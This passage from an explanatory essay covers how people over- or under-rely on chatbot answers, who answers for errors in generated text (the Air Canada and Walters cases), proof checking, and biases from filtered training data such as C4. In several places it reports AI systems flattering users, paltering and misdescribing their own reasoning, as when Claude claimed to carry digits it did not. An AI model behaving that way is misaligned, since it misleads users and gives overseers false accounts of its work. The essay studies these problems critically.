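88.5p + 33.0(1 − p) = 77.9p + 64.7(1 − p)

This gives a break-even accuracy of p ≈ 0.75, below which people end up worse informed using the AI than searching for themselves. The figure applies only to these questions, and people might well trust a better system more.

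Yazan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a newer model, GPT-4.1, which could search the web. Each of their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote most of the questions themselves.

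Whether participants checked answers depended on the person. Eighty-two participants opened at least one page other than an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. People who already trusted chatbots checked much less. Trust made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

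GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a better one would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the researchers had decided in advance which answers would be wrong. The experiment tests how readers treat a fluent error when a search engine is one click away. It provides little evidence of how often they would meet such an error today.

### Rejecting good answers

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were much less likely to accept an answer if they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot. This helped them when the answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Some participants always checked because they had underestimated the chatbot.

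People can also do worse by overruling a model. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had little specialist knowledge, so the problem was more that they overruled the model on the wrong questions than that they deferred to it too often.

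The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study may have rated good answers lower because of their source, although different physicians rated the labelled and unlabelled versions. The public showed a similar but weaker preference. A third group, shown randomly assigned labels, trusted accurate GPT-3 answers more when they were labelled "Doctor" than when they were labelled "AI". Automation bias would predict the opposite. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little therefore depends partly on whether they know it is a machine.

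### Fewer errors and less checking

Readers who meet fewer errors have less reason to look for them. In a hypothetical case, a system improves from 90% to 98% accuracy, and its readers go from catching one error in four to catching one in 20.

| Out of 1,000 answers | 90% accurate | 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that readers catch | 25 | 1 |
| Errors that readers miss | 75 | 19 |
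| Share of errors missed | 75% | 95% |

The number of missed errors is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of answers, e the error rate and d the share of errors that readers catch. Readers miss about a quarter as many errors with the better system, even though they catch a smaller share of them. The better system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, so even readers who caught none of them would miss fewer than they do with the worse system.

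More use could cancel the benefit of a better system. If people ask it four times as many questions, they miss 76 errors, compared with 75 using the weaker system. They may also start to ask about drug doses and contracts instead of recipes, so each missed error would do more damage.

Some loss of vigilance is reasonable, because checking every answer thoroughly takes the same effort with both systems but finds an error in one of every ten answers with the first and one of every 50 with the second. Organisations that rely on readers to catch errors are at risk, because readers check less carefully as the system improves. None of these experiments followed the same readers as a system improved, so how quickly vigilance declines is unknown.

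### One answer in place of a list

In 2022, the information scientist Chirag Shah and Bender applied the critique to search engines. Researchers at Google had proposed replacing lists of search results with answers written by a language model. Shah and Bender objected that people also learn from searching what sources exist and how far to trust each one. Bender still considers chatbots unsuitable for finding information.

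Suppose someone wants to know whether a houseplant is poisonous to cats. A list of search results might include a veterinary school, a shop that sells the plant and a forum post from an owner who says her cat was fine. The reader can see that the sources disagree, that the shop has something to sell and that the forum post describes only one cat. A language model's answer may combine all three in one paragraph in the same even tone. Even if the answer is correct, the reader loses the cues she would have used to judge it and does not learn where to look next time.

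People don't always use a list of search results well. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, in which searching online to check an article made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading one as true. They also cite comparisons in which people using chatbots performed about as well as people using search engines, with less effort. In another comparison, on shopping research, people using a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on tasks where it was often wrong.

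In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting a second AI tool predicted better answers, but opening ordinary web pages did not. Participants chose their own sources, so other differences between participants may explain this. The second tool was associated with higher accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. It seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones, as one would expect if different models often make the same mistakes.

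Most chatbots that search the web now show links, which should restore some of what Shah and Bender feared people would lose. The links help only if they are accurate and people use them.

### Answers about the news

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants report and attribute news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs and assessed the answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

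The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to EBU (2025), 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or wrong attributions), and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

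The most common fault was sourcing, which Shah and Bender had worried about. When an assistant attributes a false claim to a broadcaster, it gives readers a misleading cue about whether to trust the claim. But the study examined answers, not readers, so we can't tell from it how many people would have believed the errors. It also had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, and the broadcasters compete with the assistants for an audience.

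The share of the assistants' answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, though they are a poor guide to today's error rates. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

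*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes newer audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A reader who followed every link might find each sentence supported and still be misled.

Well-known names make answers more persuasive. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news outlets they cited. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) adds that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both articles appeared in a trade publication for the news industry, and the industry has an interest in the first result. If both are right, an outlet's name can make readers trust a claim the outlet never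 made, and few of them will find out.

### Doubt, links and explanations

To reduce overreliance, Kim and colleagues began some of an AI's answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Participants who saw these phrases on half of the answers agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who never saw them. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%, and came close to the 74.2% accuracy of participants who worked without AI. The researchers placed the phrases at random, so expressing doubt where the AI was more likely to be wrong might have helped more.

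Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But the two versions did not differ significantly on agreement or accuracy, so the advantage of the first person is uncertain. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their trust intentions from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives a company that wants people to come back a reason to leave it out.

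Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's".

Steyvers and colleagues selected from their data the cases in which the model's wording matched its confidence. In these cases readers were better at telling right answers from wrong, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Doubt is most useful to readers who can act on it, as Kim and colleagues' participants could by searching.

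*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment comparing links with explanations. In it, 308 people answered factual questions after seeing a model's answer, with or without an explanation and three links. The table shows the share who agreed with the model.

| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
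| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help, so the wrong answer often sounded more natural. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links helped in both cases, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

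Participants were more accurate, however, when a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. As models become more coherent, readers will get fewer such clues.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of links from commercial assistants. Participants still opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened links for about a third of the questions but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it. Links from Yazan and colleagues' chatbot accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

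### Warnings, friction and less human wording

General warnings are the easiest remedy for a company to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find that the evidence for them is the weakest and most mixed. In one study they reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how closely medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense because a warning attached to every answer doesn't help people choose which ones to check.

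It is easier to make people wary of a model's advice than to help them tell good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then after seeing a model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also became more reluctant to accept good advice.

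Friction means making people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and results so far are mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that friction could reduce overreliance on AI suggestions about nutrition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt with people reviewing AI output for a writing task. Those who received a "what-if" prompt judged the output more accurately than those who received no prompt. Those who received a prompt about assumptions, or both prompts together, judged it less accurately than those who received none. Friction takes time whether or not it helps, so a designer would need to test each version before adding it.

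Describing the software in less human terms is most closely connected to the 2021 paper's worry about imitation. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest replacing "chatbot" with "conversation simulator", "answer" with "output" and "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation". They present these as better habits for people who write and talk about the software, but give no evidence that the new terms change how much anyone relies on it.

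Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's tone. Half of their participants saw a warm version, which used emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Participants who saw it did not give significantly fewer correct answers, because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's mistake chose another wrong option. The finding supports removing flattery and emojis, which carry no information about the question.

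Removing the first person is harder to justify. "I'm not sure" suggests a speaker with a state of mind, an illusion Bender wants designers to avoid, but this wording also significantly reduced agreement in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The alternative "This answer may be wrong" is close to the impersonal phrasing that had no significant effect.

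## Who answers for text that no person wrote

"I'm not sure" is more informative when the speaker will have to answer for a mistake. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. The customer can ask how she knows. If she is wrong, she should correct her advice and may have to explain herself to a regulator. Knowing this beforehand gives her a reason to check, so the customer has some evidence that her advice is sound even if he never questions it.

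Bender and colleagues wrote only a few lines on why truthfulness suffers when no speaker is accountable, but that argument is probably the best one for their view. Accountability puts pressure on people to avoid errors and correct them. It does not guarantee truth, since pharmacists make mistakes, and a kitchen scale can be accurate without it.

A chatbot can also give reasons when asked and apologise when a user points out an error. But the reasons may have little to do with how it reached the answer, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one but had used a different method. An apology in one conversation does not normally correct the answer that the next user gets.

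### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Philosophers use "testimony" for learning something from another person's word. It usually comes through an assertion, a statement the speaker puts forward as true. An article in The Conversation applies the assurance theory of testimony to ChatGPT. According to the theory, a speaker gives the listener a kind of guarantee. If a friend says it is raining and later admits to having guessed, the listener can feel let down even if it was raining, because the guarantee was empty. Löhr adds in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that speakers owe the truth to particular people. If Ann tells Ben that the bank opens on Sundays and it doesn't, Ben can demand an explanation, but a stranger who overheard them normally can't.

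Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. People also call a false date in a chatbot's biography a hallucination, but not a false date in a short story they asked it for, which implies that only the biography presented the date as a fact. And unlike talking clocks, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw what they write. Many philosophers, however, hold that to assert something, a speaker must have understanding, beliefs, intentions and some grasp of what the listener thinks, and must be subject to the rules of asserting.

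The objection about rules comes closest to Bender and colleagues' concern. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can make assertions only if its listeners can punish it for breaking the rules. This requires that listeners track its credibility, that it be sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility be bad for it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings during post-training shape what it produces. But a chatbot has no interests, so in Butlin and Viebahn's view nothing can be bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaints button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature.

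Someone who only wants to know the temperature may not mind that a thermometer can't answer for its errors, since it does get corrected. But only the manufacturer has a reason to be careful before the first complaint, because bad thermometers lose customers. This suggests treating the company, rather than the software, as the speaker. The philosopher Philip Nickel made a proposal of this kind in 2013. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, she speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne reply that in most chatbot conversations nobody is in the father's position, because no one at the company chose or approved the sentences. The proposal works better for a police department that lets software issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for all of them.

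Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests instead that users are playing make-believe, in which the chatbot is a character who makes assertions. Williams and Bayne think this treats chatbots too much like calculators, and prefer to call them "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her parents ask what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly. The description is sensible but offers readers little protection. People make allowances for a toddler because she sounds like one, but a chatbot's partial assertions read like the work of an educated adult.

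People may be able to learn from a chatbot even if it doesn't assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes the example of an airport announcement, which gives travellers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it. However, travellers believe the computer because an airport vouches for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) traces the support for a model's output to its training text, much of which people wrote as testimony. A model reproduces those people's words but lacks their standing as witnesses, and the words count as evidence only if their corrections also survive training. If a newspaper printed a rumour and later retracted it, a model that learned only the rumour would be repeating a retracted claim.

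### Indifference to truth

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, drew a harsher conclusion in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, while a student bluffing about a book she hasn't read cares only whether her remarks sound right.

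Hicks and colleagues call such speech "hard" bullshit if the speaker also wants to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" if he does not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions it cannot intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from designers who built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. Its true statements also count as bullshit, since a bluffer is often right. They make a case for hard bullshit too, on the grounds that ChatGPT passes itself off as a conversation partner with beliefs, but they admit that this depends on disputed theories of mind.

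Critics also object to the word "hallucination". It suggests a lapse in a system that normally perceives the world, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same process. The word may also help a company blame the model for errors that the company should answer for.

The first half of Hicks and colleagues' argument is too broad. It would also cover the railway announcement software, which has no intentions either, but nobody would call its announcements bullshit. They could reply that the railway designed the software to pass on accurate information. That is a good reply, but the argument then has to rest on what a system's developers designed and trained it to do.

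Critics also object that indifference presupposes a mind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, questions whether Frankfurt's moral category applies to a language model. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that bullshit needs an ulterior motive, since an actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether his lines are true but is not bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues can define soft bullshit so that it needs no motive, but then the word's moral criticism has to fall on the people who build, sell or use the software, such as a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is right.

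Butlin and Viebahn think the right kind of fine-tuning can give a model the function of producing true sentences, in which case its design is not indifferent to truth. Whether fine-tuning does this depends on what it rewards. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that every kind of bullshit it measured increased after such training, including empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements).

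*The Polite Liar* overstates its case by treating truth as irrelevant to the ratings, because raters who notice an error will usually mark the answer down. But they can't penalise errors they miss, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers are poor at noticing errors. Training on mathematics problems or program tests does reward correct answers. Hicks and colleagues' label may therefore fit a model when it writes a sales pitch but not when the same model writes a proof. Routledge recommends narrower terms, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis and "botlicking" for flattery.

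### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals can hold a company responsible for text whether or not philosophers agree that anyone asserted it. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and Moffatt claimed the difference in price.

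In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him wrong information through its chatbot, and he lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline was negligent because it failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that the damages came to $650.88.

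Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

The airline therefore had to answer for its own carelessness, and the tribunal did not need a theory of machine assertion. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it in the month that ChatGPT came out. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a modest extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow lawyers that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

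### A false accusation against a radio host

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, filed in Georgia in 2023, the radio host Mark Walters sued the company that made ChatGPT. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked the chatbot to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes Walters's case as apparently the first lawsuit over a defamatory statement by a chatbot.

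The court allowed the case to proceed at first, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, any one of which would have been enough, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. First, she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him that it could be inaccurate. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that Riehl knew the version he was using had a cutoff date before the lawsuit, and that he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, through either negligence or "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures. Third, he had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

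Nobody had to pay for the false accusation, but the judge did not rule that AI companies can never be liable for defamation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects harder cases in which readers believe a false statement and spread it. She thinks it is still unsettled who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement. In England and Wales, a claimant would also have to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

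The judge relied on warnings, but a warning can help a company in court without making readers more careful, as the study of medical students suggests. Warnings also reach only the person using the chatbot, and Walters took no part in the conversation. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers this much weight as people rely more on chatbots. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a broader danger, that the work of evaluating a claim passes from the system to the user, who can easily skip it.

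The outcomes differed largely because Moffatt believed Air Canada's chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl realized that ChatGPT's claims about Walters were false. The companies' positions also differed, since Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares, while OpenAI had never endorsed any claim about Walters.

Löhr thinks that companies must answer for defective products and for orders that customers place through an assistant, but not for every false remark, such as an assistant's mistaken claim that the sun is shining. Moffatt's case is a partial counterexample, because Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for relying on one false statement. But neither ruling establishes that anyone must answer for a general-purpose chatbot's reply to a question about chest pain. The premise that nobody need answer for a model's text is therefore false for some companies'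 customer service but still plausible for much of what general-purpose chatbots write.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Readers don't need an accountable speaker if they can check the text themselves, and mathematics has the best methods for checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

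Readers of the remaining roughly 400 papers have to follow the argument themselves or trust OpenAI. Lean, the proof checker that verified the Unique Games proof, would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers, as an accountable author should.

Lean checks that the code proves the formal statement in the file, but a person has to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper. If someone mistakenly writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about them, because no such numbers exist.

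*Epistemic Alignment* (2025) suggests formal verification for mathematical proofs and, for other claims, citations that users can follow to the evidence. Without citations, users have to rely on the model itself. Software can check parts of medical and legal advice. If the dose of a drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kilograms, a program can confirm that she needs 200 milligrams. But it can't prove that the drug is right for her, because she may have a kidney problem that her parents forgot to mention. Software can also confirm that a court case exists, which would have saved some lawyers from sanctions for invented citations. But no proof checker can verify a prediction of how a judge will apply that case to a tenant's dispute.

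### Authors who vouch for a paper

Readers can also rely on a person who has studied the text and puts her name to it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules that take this approach for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI but can submit no more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

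These rules provide what Butlin and Viebahn find missing in chatbots. Other researchers can keep track of a named author's record, the author knows that they do, and a bad reputation can damage her career. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* likewise observes that review and correction can become possible when a person or institution takes up a model's output. The video is evidence that an author understands the main ideas, but individual lines could still be wrong. Lean can check those lines even if no one understands them, so a paper with both is easier to trust than a paper with only one.

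Having a person vouch for every piece of medical or legal advice would be much harder. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), contained 1,665 papers, while the hypothetical medical service described earlier answers two million questions a day. If a doctor spent two minutes on each answer, the service would need more than 8,000 doctors working eight-hour days. Two minutes is also too short to examine a patient or read a client's papers, and the doctors would probably check less carefully if they rarely found a mistake.

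Anyone who finds a mistake in a public paper can report it to everyone else, but a chatbot's advice about chest pain or an eviction notice usually has only one reader, so strangers can't help catch the errors. That reader asked because she didn't know the answer, and she may have to act on the advice that night.

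## Training data that nobody has fully documented

Someone who gets worrying advice from a chatbot usually can't find out what text the advice is based on. The model learned from a vast number of web pages, and in most cases its developer has not said which ones. Bender and colleagues argued that such collections favour people who already dominate public discussion, and that nobody can correct the imbalance without knowing what a collection contains.

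### How web text comes to favour some views

The selection starts with who is online, and younger people and people in rich countries write more of the web than others do. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of the people who write Wikipedia, 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. These figures are old, and the Reddit figures describe the people who chose the links, not the people who wrote the pages.

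Some people leave social media platforms or lose their accounts. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. Others write on sites that crawlers are less likely to find, because crawlers collect pages by following links. Some older people in Britain and the United States, for example, prefer to discuss age discrimination on blogs, and few other sites link to those blogs.

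Developers then filter the pages that crawlers collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled GPT-2's training data, Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the tastes of Reddit users influenced GPT-3 as well. Nobody measured what else the classifier removed. Google's researchers filtered another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list also includes "twink", a word common on sites that gay men run for each other.

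Small losses compound. Suppose a group makes up 20% of English speakers, and each of these four stages keeps the group's text at 80% of the rate for everyone else. The group's share of the final collection is

0.2 × 0.8⁴ / (0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 9%

Collecting ten times as much text in the same way would leave the share at 9%, which is why "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that size doesn't guarantee diversity.

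The paper goes further and says that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population, but its evidence for this is weaker. It cites a study that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, but these counts don't show whether such views are more common there than among people in general.

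### An audit of C4

A month after the parrots paper appeared, Dodge, Sap, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues tested what the blocklist had done to C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4 contains 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens from a single crawl of the web in April 2019. The researchers rebuilt it with and without the blocklist and compared the two versions.

They sorted the documents by variety of English, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The team read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive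 nor sexual. In a larger sample of removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly about sex. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

The list also removed a disproportionate share of long documents. It discarded about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average discarded document was more than three times as long as the average one kept. A long medical article has more chances to contain one forbidden word than a short advertisement.

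This confirms the paper's prediction about filters, but the blocklist explains only part of the imbalance. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents, which implies about 0.11% before the blocklist. Most of the shortage therefore either arose earlier or reflects the difficulty of classifying web pages with a model built for tweets.

The audit found that the largest source of text was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. About 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States, although many Nigerian sites use foreign servers.

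Knowing the sources also let Dodge and colleagues look for the origin of a bias. A question-answering model built on C4 tended to pair "Jewish" with favourable descriptions and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was narrower in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers say they did not prove that the text caused the model's bias, which would have required training a second model on altered text.

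Later datasets used other filters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that checked web addresses before any text, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. This filter keeps a medical page that uses a forbidden word in its text, but it removes every page on a blocked site, including harmless ones.

### Prejudice about dialect

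Filtering a dialect out of training data leaves a model with fewer examples of how the dialect's speakers write about themselves. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested what language models associate with African American English. They gave the models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about each text's writer without mentioning race.

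The models linked the African American English texts to more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they were more likely to convict the speaker and to choose a death sentence. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. Training on human ratings had widened this gap, because it improved what the models wrote explicitly about race but did not remove their bias against the dialect.

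The paired texts are good evidence that dialect itself changes the output, but they don't identify the cause, which could be hostile text about the dialect's speakers, a shortage of text by them, or both. GPT-4 was the newest model tested, so the size of the effect would have to be measured again in the assistants of late 2026. The same method would work on any of them, since it only requires entering text.

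### Old meanings and recycled text

A fixed collection of training text also goes out of date. Bender and colleagues use the term value-lock for the risk that technology built on language models preserves older, less inclusive understandings after society has changed. Their example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to create or update articles about earlier ones. A model trained before those edits would have learned the older account. A movement that journalists ignored might leave hardly any text for a model to learn from.

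"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted that retraining would cost too much for even large companies to keep their models current. This objection is now weaker for facts, because some systems can search the web for current articles. Value-lock is harder to rule out for associations, such as the one between a dialect and a kind of job, because people don't search for those.

Training on generated text could strengthen value lock. Model collapse is a decline in quality or variety when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare language disappears first. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using an expression in each sentence, and it writes 10,000 sentences that become the next model's entire training set. The chance that the expression is missing is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, and the next model then has no way to learn it. For an expression ten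 times as common, the chance is less than 0.01%.

In their paper *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that this most threatens small languages and marginalised communities. They cite an estimate that about 30% of the internet was generated content by 2025. If speakers of a language with little text online adopt AI writing tools as readily as everyone else, generated text will soon make up a larger share of the text in that language. Those communities also have the fewest resources to collect new human text. Automatic filters for generated text may misclassify unusual human writing, much as the blocklist misclassified medical pages as pornography.

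In a small experiment, Jarvis and colleagues added GPT-2's output in several languages to a set of human-written sentences. The distributions moved together, which fits their argument. But Swedish and Polish moved most, and neither is an especially neglected language. GPT-2 is also a seven-year-old model that learned mostly from English, so its Albanian is weak evidence of what a current assistant would write.

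Their paper gives the case against alarm fairly. The most dramatic collapses happened in experiments that replaced all the human text at each generation, which no developer needs to do. If the human sentences stay in the training set, the rare expression in the example above survives. Other researchers have found that models stabilise after a few generations, and one estimate is that people could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that these reassuring findings assume plenty of human text, which English has and many languages lack. That is a reasonable argument for looking for damage in those languages first, but so far they have little direct evidence of damage to any particular language.

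### What a user cannot tell

Copyright holders and privacy regulators want to know what is in training data, and so might anyone deciding whether to trust a model's answer. Without that information, the most obvious problem for the reader is that they can't trace the answer to its source. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost word for word, but without quotation marks or an author's name, so even a real quotation looks like the rest of the output.

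Test scores are also hard to interpret. If the answers to a test were in the training text, a high score may show only that the model saw them. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained exact copies of 15% of the reference summaries in one test of summarising news and 25% of those in a test of summarising short posts. In another test, the model must judge whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contained more than half of the sentences but fewer than 2% of the questions. This overlap is less serious because the sentence alone doesn't reveal the correct response. OpenAI tried to keep test questions out of GPT-3's training data, but it discovered a bug in its filter after training and decided that retraining would cost too much.

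Outsiders can rarely repeat that check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for.

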